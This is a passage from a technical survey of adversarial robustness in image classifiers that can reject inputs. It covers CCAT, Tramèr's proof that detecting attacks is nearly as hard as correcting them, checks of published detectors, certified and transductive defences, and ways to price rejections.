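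Their error measure is the share of test images for which some accepted version within the budget is misclassified, counting only images that have at least one such accepted version. Rejecting a perturbed image therefore does not count as an error, as in robust error with detection. The table gives this error in percent. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the L0 norm is the number of values changed, and a frame attack can change the pixels in a border two or three pixels wide. Where two budgets appear, the first is for MNIST and the second for the other datasets.

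| Attack | Budget | MNIST, AT | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, as in training | 0.3; 0.03 | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L∞, larger | 0.4; 0.06 | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 3; 2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1 | 18; 24 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0 | 15; 10 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
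| Frame | border | 73.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT had a lower error than AT against every unseen attack in the table, and the differences on MNIST and SVHN were mostly large. The clearest support for the idea behind the method is the MNIST result at a larger L∞ budget of 0.4, where the AT network failed on every image and CCAT on about one in eight. On CIFAR-10, CCAT was barely better than AT against larger L∞ attacks and worse against the attack used in training. A TRADES network had a much lower error against these L∞ attacks, 43.5% at the training budget and 81.0% at the larger one, though it also had about ten times as many weights. CCAT still had lower errors than TRADES against L2, L1 and L0 attacks.

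Stutz and colleagues also started from random noise and searched for a nearby image that the network would accept. The CCAT networks rejected every such image on all three datasets, while the AT networks accepted at least 75%. On clean CIFAR-10 images, CCAT's error without rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for AT and 8.3% for a network trained without attacks.

Almost all of CCAT's robustness comes from rejection. In a separate comparison using only the confidence-maximising version of PGD, its error at the training budget was 38.5% with the threshold and 91.0% without it on SVHN, and 63.0% and 95.0% on CIFAR-10. For AT, removing the threshold raised the error by only 2.0 points on SVHN and 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. CCAT's new labels matter more than its training attack. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on the same attack but with ordinary labels, its error on SVHN was 52.5%,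 close to the 54.9% of plain AT.

These errors are lower limits, and there were signs at the time that some were too low. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6% for CCAT, far below the 39.1% from all the runs combined. For AT the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Increasing the confidence-maximising attack from 200 to 1,000 steps, from an unperturbed start, also raised CCAT's error from 5.0% to 22.8%.

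Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence that CCAT is harder to attack. It also suggests that a better attack would find more errors, because the runs had not converged on a common result the way Mądry and colleagues' restarts did on MNIST. Chen and colleagues later built such an attack, which found the most additional errors on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### Rejecting images whose class is still recoverable

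Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4. The network rejected 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. An adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold scored 0% on the same measure. But for 99.30% of the test images, CCAT rejected at least one perturbation no larger than 0.02, which is a twentieth of the attacker's budget and about five steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

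The training label accounts well for the rise in CCAT's error. When Chen and colleagues counted rejections as errors for perturbations of up to 0.004, the error rose only from 24.5% to 25.2%, but when they raised the limit to 0.02, it rose to 99.4%. Between these two limits, the label's target for the right class falls from 0.89 to 0.55. If the threshold on MNIST were 0.6, as on SVHN, a network that matched its targets would begin to reject attacked images at a perturbation of about 0.017.

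At a perturbation of 0.02, however, the label still gives the right class a target eleven times that of any other class, so a network that had learned it perfectly could return the right answer. The threshold rejects that answer because it is applied only to the top score, regardless of its lead over the others. Small perturbations on MNIST are easy to correct with adversarial training. In Chen and colleagues' tests with perturbations of up to 0.3, the adversarially trained network had an error of 8.4% when rejections of perturbed images were not counted as errors. Counting rejections as errors for perturbations of up to 0.03 raised this only to 8.5%, compared with 100% for CCAT.

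The 99.30% figure is a worst case. It measures how often an attacker can find a small perturbation that the network rejects, not how often the network would reject a random change of the same size. But CCAT also rejected all of the lightly perturbed digits that Fentham and colleagues used, which came from a transfer attack not designed to force rejections. CCAT's top class is less reliable against an open-box attack of the same size, which cut its accuracy without a rejection threshold from 91.2% to 44.8%.

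A slower fall in λ might reduce the problem. With ρ = 1, the target for the right class at a perturbation of 0.02 on MNIST would be 0.94 instead of 0.55. Stutz and colleagues tried this value on SVHN, where it raised the error from 38.5% to 43.0%, and on CIFAR-10, where it raised the error from 63.0% to 72.4%. They did not measure how many weak perturbations each version rejected. Their error measure does not count such rejections as errors, so it could not have shown any benefit from the slower fall.

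### The case for rejecting every attack

Stutz and colleagues count rejecting an adversarial image as a success, however small the perturbation. They take care to limit the rejection of clean images, and call it unacceptable to reject a significant fraction of those the network classifies correctly. This is reasonable if honest users send clean images and only attackers send perturbed ones, because attackers aren't entitled to a correct answer.

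The case for abstaining is weaker when an honest user's image has been altered before it reaches the classifier. A third party may have tampered with it, as with the speed-limit sign in Chen and colleagues' example, or it may have picked up noise or blur. Stutz and colleagues tested ordinary damage such as noise and blur on CIFAR-10 and found an error of 8.5% for CCAT, compared with 16.2% for AT. But this is the error among accepted images, so it doesn't show how many damaged images CCAT rejected.

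Fentham and colleagues consider CCAT ideal for uses that cannot tolerate any uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. In other uses, they point out, its rejections create work for whatever handles the rejected inputs, such as a person or a larger program. Their figures imply that rejecting all the lightly perturbed digits from the transfer attack is worthwhile only if an error is more than about eleven times as bad as a rejection. Under the open-box attack, CCAT without a threshold was wrong 55.2% of the time, so an error would need to be only about twice as bad as a rejection for rejecting every input to be worthwhile.

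Both calculations assume that each rejection carries the same penalty, however many there are. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 can force CCAT to reject almost any MNIST digit, so the fallback may have to handle every image the attacker can reach. A human reviewer who can check one image in a hundred would be overwhelmed. A second network could keep up, but it would have to classify the perturbed images correctly.

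## The proof that detecting attacks is nearly as hard as correcting them

A detector here is a classifier that can reject inputs. It is robust on an input if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within a perturbation budget ε. Tramèr proved in 2022 that a detector robust within ε can, in principle, be turned into a classifier that classifies attacked inputs correctly within ε/2. The reverse also holds.

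### From a detector to a classifier

The first construction starts with a detector and an input x̂ that an attacker may have perturbed. If the detector accepts x̂, the new classifier returns the class the detector assigns to it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and returns the class of x′. If no such input exists, the classifier guesses a class.

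Suppose inputs are numbers on a line, and the only clean inputs are 0, in class A, and 5, in class B. The detector returns A within 0.5 of 0, returns B within 0.5 of 5, and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 4, because an attacker has to move either clean input by more than 4 to reach a number that the detector accepts as the other class. If the attacker moves 0 to 1.8, the detector rejects it. The classifier searches from −0.2 to 3.8, where the detector accepts only the numbers from −0.2 to 0.5. The detector returns A for all of them, so the classifier correctly answers A.

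The general proof needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′)

Suppose the detector is robust on x at ε, and the attacker has moved x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away. The search always finds an input, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any x′ the search returns is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. The detector either rejects an input that close to x or classifies it correctly. It did not reject x′, so the class it gives x′ is right.

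The argument works one input at a time, so the error rates carry over. A detector with clean error α and robust error with detection β at ε gives a classifier with clean error at most α and standard robust error at most β at ε/2. The example also shows why the budget halves. If the attacker moves the input from 0 to 3, the detector safely rejects it, but the classifier searches from 1 to 5, finds only B, and misclassifies the input.

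Chen and colleagues measured 75.5% robust accuracy with detection for CCAT on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. If that figure is right, the construction would classify at least 75.5% of digits correctly under every perturbation up to 0.2. The CCAT network would therefore contain enough information to recover the class of most lightly perturbed digits it rejects, given an unlimited search.

### From a classifier to a detector

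The second construction starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The new detector looks for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier puts in a different class from x̂. If it finds one, it rejects x̂; otherwise, it returns the classifier's answer.

On the same line, a classifier that answers A below 2.5 and B above is robust at 2 for both clean inputs. The detector rejects everything between 0.5 and 4.5, because each number in that range is within 2 of a number that gets the other label. An attacker who starts at 0 has to move more than 4 to get an accepted wrong answer.

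To prove this in general, suppose the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong class. The classifier must then return that wrong class everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier is wrong there and is therefore not robust on x.

Tramèr states both results for any metric, but the second proof also needs a midpoint to exist. One always exists under the L∞ and L2 norms, but may not when the attack budget limits the number of changed pixels. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, no image is within one changed pixel of both.

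Unlike the first construction, the second also lowers clean accuracy. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier's answer stays the same everywhere within ε/2 of that image. If a classifier is right on 85% of clean images but robust at ε/2 on only 60%, the detector answers 60% correctly and rejects the 25% that the classifier gets right but not robustly. Stutz and colleagues would consider that many clean rejections unacceptable.

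### Clean images as codewords

Tramèr compares the first construction to minimum-distance decoding, in which an error-correcting code decodes a received word to the nearest codeword. Clean images correspond to codewords, and perturbations correspond to flipped bits. A code can correct about half as many errors as it can detect, and the theorem has the same factor of two.

The main difference from decoding a short code is the search. A decoder can compare the damaged string with every codeword on a list. There is no list of all clean images, so the classifier has to search the space of all images for one that a neural network accepts. This is a non-convex optimisation problem with no known efficient solution, and the second construction requires a similar search. Output codes make decoding easy by applying it to short bit strings instead of pixels. But the theorem still covers the whole system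 from pixels to answer, and attackers have broken output-code defences by flipping more bits than the code could handle.

Neither construction needs more training data, since each uses the trained network unchanged. Limits on what any classifier can achieve with a given amount of data therefore also apply to detectors at twice the budget, as do proofs that some tasks force a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. (Tramèr gives half the budget here, which looks like a mistake, because the theorem turns a detector at 2ε into a classifier at ε.) Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to *compute* don't extend to detectors, because the constructed classifier is also hard to compute.

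The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker overwrites one small region of an image. Patch size isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which the proofs require. For example, a patch in the top left corner followed by another in the bottom right makes two small changes, but a single patch that made both would have to cover most of the image.

### Fourteen detectors put to the test

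So far, the theorem has mainly been used to check published results. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, then an inefficient classifier exists with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2021, the best real classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. Researchers would treat a 90% classifier as a breakthrough and look hard for mistakes, so Tramèr argues that they should be equally suspicious of the detector.

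Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021. Many of the original papers did not report robust error with detection, so he bounded it by adding three rates:

R⊥(ε) ≤ false positives + false negatives + clean error

False positives are clean images that the detector rejects, and false negatives are attacked images that it misses. For a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the sum is 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%, so its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%. The bound counts some images twice, so the papers' actual claims may be stronger than it suggests.

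In the clearest case, Miller and colleagues reported results in 2019 that imply 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. By the theorem, an inefficient classifier would then reach 75% at 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr could find, from 2021, reached 30%. Tramèr used that classifier for comparison at L2 budgets from 0.85 to 2, so a network trained specifically for 1.45 might have done better, though 45 points is a large gap to close.

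The table gives eight of the sixteen comparisons (two detectors appear on two datasets each). The last column gives the accuracy of a strong classifier under attack at half the detector's budget.

| Dataset | Detector's budget | Accuracy with detection, implied by the original paper | Classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | L2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
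| CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors imply a classifier better than the state of the art. Tramèr describes all twelve classifiers as far superior, but this is too strong for the one in the last row, which is only 2 points better. The MNIST result at an L2 distance of 8.9 is the least believable. That distance is larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a "4" with a real "9".

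Most of the original evaluations used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and the adaptive attacks in the others were probably too weak. Later attacks broke several of these defences completely.

A high detection figure could be correct if unlimited computation at test time makes classification much more robust. Tramèr doubts that it does, because lack of data seems to be what limits robustness. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's *training* images, and for one synthetic task, more robustness provably requires more data, however much computation is available. His argument rests on current experience, and the theorem relating detection to correction doesn't settle whether he is right.

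The check is still useful for newer detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that, under an adaptive attack, adding a detector raised robust accuracy from 55.88% to 83.08% on one adversarially trained classifier and from 6.84% to 77.44% on a much weaker one. These figures do not appear to account for clean images that the detector rejects, which would have to be subtracted before applying the theorem. Even so, a gain of 71 points on a classifier with almost no robustness of its own needs to be confirmed by a second team's attacks.

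### Detectors that come with a proof

Stronger attacks can't overturn a certified defence, because it comes with a proof for each test image that no perturbation within the budget causes an accepted wrong answer. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, built a certified detector by giving the network an extra "abstain" class. They used interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values the attacker could give each pixel and works out, layer by layer, the range that each neuron could then take. An image passes if, for every wrong class k,

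min over z of max( z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0

where z runs over the possible output scores, y is the right class and a is the abstain class. In other words, no attack can put a wrong class ahead of both the right class and abstention.

Tramèr compared this detector with the best certified classifier of 2020. On CIFAR-10, the detector had a certified accuracy of 37% at 8/255 (36.4% would be more exact, since the detector's own paper gives an error of 63.63%), and the classifier had 39% at 4/255. At 16/255 and 8/255 respectively, the figures were 32% and 33%. The close match is consistent with the factor of two, though Tramèr considers it weaker evidence than the survey. Unlimited computation helps with certification, since a brute-force check of every perturbation could certify any robust network.

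Another reason for caution comes from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), which used several abstain classes and lowered the certified error to 57.55% at 8/255 and 62.81% at 16/255. But at 16/255 the network's error on clean images was 66.25%, higher than its certified error. This is possible because the condition above is satisfied when the network abstains on the clean image. Under the measure in the theorem, this network's accuracy at 16/255 could be at most 33.75%, again close to the 2020 classifier's 33% at 8/255. The earlier detector was evaluated with the same kind of test, so its 37% may be a little generous.

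Certified figures also depend on how tight the verification method is. Baharlouei and colleagues cut their certified error at 8/255 from 61.45% to 57.55% by checking the same network with a tighter method. Certified classifiers have also improved since 2020. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy so far for standard ReLU networks, although SortNet, a specialised design that limits how fast the output can change, is still ahead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

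A certified classifier can also serve as a practical version of the second construction by returning its answer when the proof succeeds and rejecting the input when it fails. This rejects some inputs unnecessarily, because the proof can fail on a safe input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) builds a detector from certified margins, which are distances within which the classifier's answer provably can't change. Adversarially training the underlying CIFAR-10 classifier improved detection with no change to the detector, as one would expect from the theorem.

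### What rejection can still add

Tramèr concludes that the option to reject does not help robustness, "or at least, not much". Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, point out that researchers had mostly used the theorem to cast doubt on particular defences, leaving the benefits of rejection unclear. The theorem allows a benefit, since a detector can handle twice the perturbation budget of a comparable classifier. Chen and colleagues extend the result to rejections with a graded penalty.

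*Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the published version of their work, made the second construction efficient by replacing the exhaustive search with PGD. The detector runs PGD from the input to look for a point within a set rejection radius that the classifier puts in another class, and rejects the input if PGD finds one. The table compares the result with adversarially trained classifiers that cannot reject.

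| Dataset and network | Classifier at 8/255 | Classifier at 4/255 | Detector at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 47.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 42.9% | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 18.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% |

The detector's robust accuracy at 8/255 is almost identical to the classifier's at 4/255, and 9 to 17 points above the classifier's at 8/255. This gain requires only one PGD run per input, but it isn't guaranteed, because PGD can miss a nearby boundary and an attacker could look for inputs where it does. The closeness of the match may also be partly luck. Elsewhere in the same work, adversarially trained networks with rejection score 45.8% and 63.4% on CIFAR-10, so the details of training and testing matter.

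This makes only one direction practical, turning a classifier into a detector, which means more rejections. The reverse, recovering correct answers from a detector's rejections, still requires the intractable search, and Tramèr thinks an efficient version is implausible, at least with this approach.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that detecting and correcting attacks are equivalent for classification when attacker and defender both have limited resources. The equivalence fails for generative tasks, where many outputs can be acceptable. Under cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs a generative task in which a defender can correct attacks but provably cannot detect them. A retitled version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), adds that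 a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed published model. This is some evidence that extra computation at test time can help, but the proof concerns specially built generative tasks, so it is weak evidence about image classifiers.

### Rejection with a whole batch of test images

Palumbo and colleagues improve on rejection alone by combining it with transduction, in which the defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled test images, attacked or not, before choosing a model. Their defence, TLDR, first trains a classifier adversarially on both the labelled training images and the test images, using the classifier's own predictions as labels for the test images. This pushes the decision boundary away from the test images. TLDR then adds the PGD rejection rule, with a radius of a quarter of the attack budget.

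The argument divides the attacker's budget into thirds. Suppose the clean input is 0, the budget is 6 and the attacker moves the input to 6. Suppose also that the classifier gives the right class everywhere within 2 of the point a third of the way along, which means from 0 to 4. The detector accepts 6 only if the classifier's answer is constant from 4 to 8. The classifier is right at 4, so if the detector accepts 6, the classifier's answer at 6 is also right.

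For this to work, the family of classifiers must contain one that is perfectly robust at two-thirds of the attack budget. The comparable guarantee for transduction alone requires one at twice the budget. The bound on the number of training examples grows linearly with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is, whereas for rejection alone it grows exponentially. However, the defender sees only the attacked input and can't locate the point a third of the way along, so the learner may find no suitable classifier. The proof therefore guarantees success only under the same strict condition as transduction alone.

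Such a defence is hard to attack because the model changes with the test images. Palumbo and colleagues adapted an attack called GMSA. In each round, the attacker trains a copy of the defence on the current attacked images, then perturbs the images further to fool all the copies so far. Their version adds a loss term that pushes each image away from the decision boundary so that the detector will accept it. It also leaves an image unperturbed if the defence seems likely to reject or misclassify the clean version, since either counts as an error.

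Both changes mattered. On CIFAR-10, TLDR's robust accuracy was 73.9% under the full attack, 75.6% under AutoAttack and 85.3% under GMSA with its ordinary loss. The next table gives each defence's result, in percent, under the strongest attack tried on it, with L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST, rejected | MNIST, robust accuracy | CIFAR-10, rejected | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy |
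|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | – | 89.7 | – | 44.8 |
| Rejection only | 85.2 | 96.8 | 38.4 | 63.4 |
| Transduction only (best of three) | – | 94.3 | – | 54.1 |
| Both, an earlier method from 2020 | 27.4 | 72.1 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Both, TLDR | 12.6 | 97.2 | 20.8 | 73.9 |

In the MNIST columns, counting rejected perturbed images as successes gives two very different defences similar robust accuracy. Rejection alone and TLDR score within half a point of each other, but rejection alone rejects 85% of images and TLDR rejects 13%. If these rates refer to the attacked images, rejection alone classifies only 12% to 15% of them correctly, compared with 89.7% for plain adversarial training. Rejection alone would then be better than plain adversarial training only if an error were at least eight to twelve times as bad as a rejection.

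With a larger network, TLDR reached 81.6% on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 11.1% of images, and 57.9% on CIFAR-100 while rejecting 17.1%. The best classifiers without rejection or transduction reached 71.1% and 42.7%. Without its rejections, TLDR still classified at least 70.5% and 40.8% of images correctly, so much of its lead may come from rejecting images it would otherwise have misclassified. The 81.6% is at least plausible by the survey's standard, because a fixed detector with that score would imply a classifier only slightly more accurate than one that had already reached 79% at 4/255 in 2021. However, Tramèr's theorem covers only fixed detectors, not ones that retrain on the test batch.

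Training TLDR takes at most twice as long as ordinary adversarial training, but the defender has to repeat it for every new batch, and Palumbo and colleagues suggest batches about as large as the training set. That could suit a service that checks a day's uploads overnight, but not a car, which can't wait for a full batch before reading a speed-limit sign.

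## Rejecting inputs near a decision boundary, with a price on each rejection

The detector that Tramèr builds from a classifier rejects an input if another class lies within half the attack budget. That distance suits a user who counts every rejected attack as a successful defence. A user who is harmed by each rejection may prefer to reject a narrower band around the decision boundary.

### The width of the band

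In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) worked out how much is lost by rejecting a band of each width around the decision boundary. They start with an adversarially trained classifier and define an input's margin as its distance to the nearest point that the classifier assigns to another class. Their rejecting classifier returns ⊥ if the margin is at most γ, and otherwise gives the original classifier's answer.

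The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier rejects or gets wrong. The adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker with budget ε can change so that the classifier accepts them and gets them wrong. The goal is to minimise the natural error plus λ times the adversarial error, with a larger λ where a successful attack would do more harm.

Both errors can be read from one curve. Give the margin a minus sign if the classifier is wrong on the clean input, and let F(r) be the share of inputs whose signed margin is at most r. Then

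natural error = F(γ),  adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

The equality holds because a clean input gets a right answer only if the original classifier is right and the boundary is more than γ away. The inequality holds because an attacker has to cross the boundary and then go a further γ to leave the band, so a budget of ε is enough only if the signed margin is less than ε − γ. Widening the band raises the clean error and lowers the upper limit on the error under attack. The two expressions are equal at γ = ε/2, the value Tramèr chooses.

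Laidlaw and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They found that a normal distribution with mean 0.0298 and standard deviation 0.0406 fitted the margins well at small distances. The table's predictions come from that fit, and all its figures except γ are percentages.

| γ | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Natural error, predicted | Adversarial error, measured | Adversarial error, predicted limit |
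|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 23 | 50.9 | 52 |
| 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 36 | 29.2 | 36 |
| 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 52 | 11.7 | 23 |

Widening the band from 0 to 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 14 points and adversarial error by 22, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.65. Widening it from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 13 points and adversarial error by another 17.5, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.75. With λ = 1, the best of the three settings is therefore 8/255, which rejects nearly half of all clean images.

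With a band of fixed width, finding the margin requires attacking every input at test time, and the width is the same everywhere, even where a narrower band would do. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore also trained a network with an extra "abstain" output, a method they call combined abstention robustness learning (CARL). On attacked images, one version of the training loss is −log(p_y + p_a), where p_y is the probability of the right class and p_a that of abstaining. The network can make this loss small by putting its probability on either output.

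On MNIST, CARL matched the plain adversarially trained classifier's 98.4% clean accuracy and cut its adversarial error from 8.0% to 3.8%. On CIFAR-10 the gain over the band was smaller. Interpolation between the rows of the table puts CARL's adversarial error at most about 4 points below the band's at the same clean accuracy, and slightly above it at one setting. But CARL was tested against six attacks and the band against only one, a 100-step PGD, so the comparison probably favours the band. Early versions of CARL also learned to mislead the attacks used in training, which is a reason to test the final versions more rigorously.

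### Does more rejection always cost accuracy?

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, in two-class problems, enlarging the region where the classifier abstains raises the natural error and lowers the adversarial error if the boundary between the classes stays fixed. The natural error rises because the classifier now abstains on clean inputs in the added region that it used to classify correctly. The adversarial error falls because it also abstains on attacked inputs there that it used to misclassify. This holds wherever the added region lies.

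The proof works only if the added region contains some clean inputs, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. Take the number line from the previous section, with clean inputs only at 0 (class A) and 5 (class B). Rejecting everything between 1 and 4 stops many attacks without reducing clean accuracy. Clean photographs are likewise a tiny part of all possible images, so a classifier could in principle reject most attacked images without losing clean accuracy, if it could identify where the clean ones are. The result also depends on the boundary staying fixed. CARL moves the boundary as it learns to abstain, and one version on MNIST had higher clean accuracy (99.3%) and lower adversarial error (6.4%) than the plain classifier.

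Al Makdah and colleagues also ask where the abstain region should go. For inputs on a line, they minimise the adversarial error under a limit on the natural error. At the best solution, moving any edge of the region outwards removes the same amount of adversarial error per unit of natural error added. If one edge had a better ratio than another, the designer could reduce the adversarial error without adding natural error by widening the region at the first edge and narrowing it at the second. This common ratio acts as a price, even though the designer set only a limit. Sournac and colleagues also set a limit instead of a price. They fix the share of attacked inputs that the classifier must accept and minimise the errors among the accepted inputs.

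A confidence threshold gives only rough control over this trade. Al Makdah and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNIST, each with a different limit on how fast the output could change as the image changed. In the classifier with the loosest limit, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 expanded the abstain region to only about 10% of inputs, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 added the other 90%. In the classifier with the tightest limit, the region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose.

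### A price that falls with the perturbation

Both of these analyses charge for rejecting a clean input but not for rejecting a perturbed one. Chen and colleagues add a rejection loss ℓ(r), the price of rejecting an input that the attacker has moved by a distance r. A wrong answer always costs 1, and the price of a rejection lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with r. They use two forms:

step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

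ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

The step loss counts rejecting a small perturbation as an error and assigns no loss to rejecting a larger one. The ramp loss falls gradually as the perturbation grows, and a larger exponent t makes it fall faster. The table gives some values of the rejection loss for MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

| Size of perturbation | Step, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp, t = 1 | Ramp, t = 2 | Ramp, t = 4 |
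|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.27 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The penalty for rejecting an input falls as the perturbation grows because a small perturbation usually leaves the class recoverable, while a large one may not. This penalty measures how avoidable a rejection was, not how much trouble it causes. A driver who has to take over because the car rejected a speed-limit sign does the same work whether the attacker altered the sign a little or a lot, so the constant penalty c in Chow's rule is a better model for that driver. The falling penalty suits a designer who wants to know whether a defence gives up too early.

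The total robust loss combines the two kinds of harm. The attacker picks, for each input, the perturbation within budget that costs the classifier most:

L(ε) = E[ max over x′ of loss(x′) ]

where loss(x′) is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and ℓ(r) for a rejection at distance r. A classifier that never rejects has a total robust loss equal to its standard robust error.

Since different users set different prices, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. For each α between 0 and 1, they define

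R(ε, α) = E[ max( max over x′ within αε of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y }, max over x″ within ε of 1{ f(x″) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ) ]

Up to αε, the classifier has to give the right class. From there to ε, it may give the right class or reject. At α = 0 this is robust error with detection, and at α = 1 it is standard robust error, so the curve joins the two measures that the literature had treated as alternatives. (The robustness curve is one minus this error, plotted against α.)

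The curve contains the total robust loss for any price that falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε. For the step loss, the total is the height of the curve at α₀. For the ramp loss, it is a weighted average:

L(ε) = t · ∫₀¹ R(ε, α) (1 − α)^(t−1) dα

With t = 1 this is the area under the curve. With t = 2 a quarter of the weight falls on values of α above one half, and with t = 4 only a sixteenth does. A defence that rejects large perturbations but not small ones will therefore look much better at t = 4 than at t = 1.

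### How robust the original classifier must be

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 relates this curve to the robustness of a classifier that cannot reject. Take any such classifier f*, and build f_δ by rejecting every input within δε of f*'s boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. Then for every α,

R(ε, α) of f_δ ≤ standard robust error of f* at ε′, where ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }

Each term in the maximum comes from one way f_δ can fail. Suppose the attacker forces a rejection with a perturbation no larger than αε. The perturbed input is then within δε of the boundary, so the clean input is within (α + δ)ε of a point that f* gets wrong. Suppose instead that f_δ accepts a wrong answer at some x″ within ε of the clean input. Acceptance means that f* gives the same wrong answer everywhere within δε of x″. This includes the point a fraction δ of the way from x″ to the clean input, which is at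 most (1 − δ)ε from the clean input. In both cases, f* fails within ε′. The theorem is stated for two classes, but this argument works for any number.

A wider band makes accepted errors harder to cause and rejections easier. As δ grows, (α + δ) rises and (1 − δ) falls, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal:

α + δ = 1 − δ, which gives δ = (1 − α)/2 and ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2

The new classifier must answer correctly within radius αε, and must either answer correctly or reject within radius ε. The original classifier f* has to be robust to the average of the two radii. At α = 0 the average is ε/2, so Tramèr's theorem is a special case. At α = 1 there is no rejection band, and f* has to be robust to the full budget ε.

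For instance, an MNIST classifier that is robust up to 0.2 can become one that answers correctly up to 0.1 and rejects safely up to 0.3, or one that answers correctly up to 0.05 and rejects safely up to 0.35. Increasing the first radius reduces the second by the same amount.

Error-correcting codes offer the same trade-off. A code with minimum distance d can correct t errors and detect s if d ≥ t + s + 1. A decoder that corrects as many errors as it can handles up to (d − 1)/2 of them, so the condition is met when this limit is at least the average of t and s. The decoder in *Reliability on QR codes and Reed-Solomon codes* (2024) requests retransmission when the nearest codeword is too far away. A classifier can rarely request a new input, and an attacker would just send the same image again.

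On the number line, the clean inputs at 0 and 5 correspond to two codewords. Suppose the classifier must answer correctly when an input moves less than 1, and must not give a wrong answer when it moves less than 4. These two limits add up to 5, the distance between the clean inputs. The original classifier answers A below 2.5 and B above it. The formula gives a band of 1.5 on each side of 2.5, so the new classifier rejects everything from 1 to 4. If an input starts at 0 and moves towards 5, the new classifier answers A until the input has moved 1, then rejects it until it has moved past 4.

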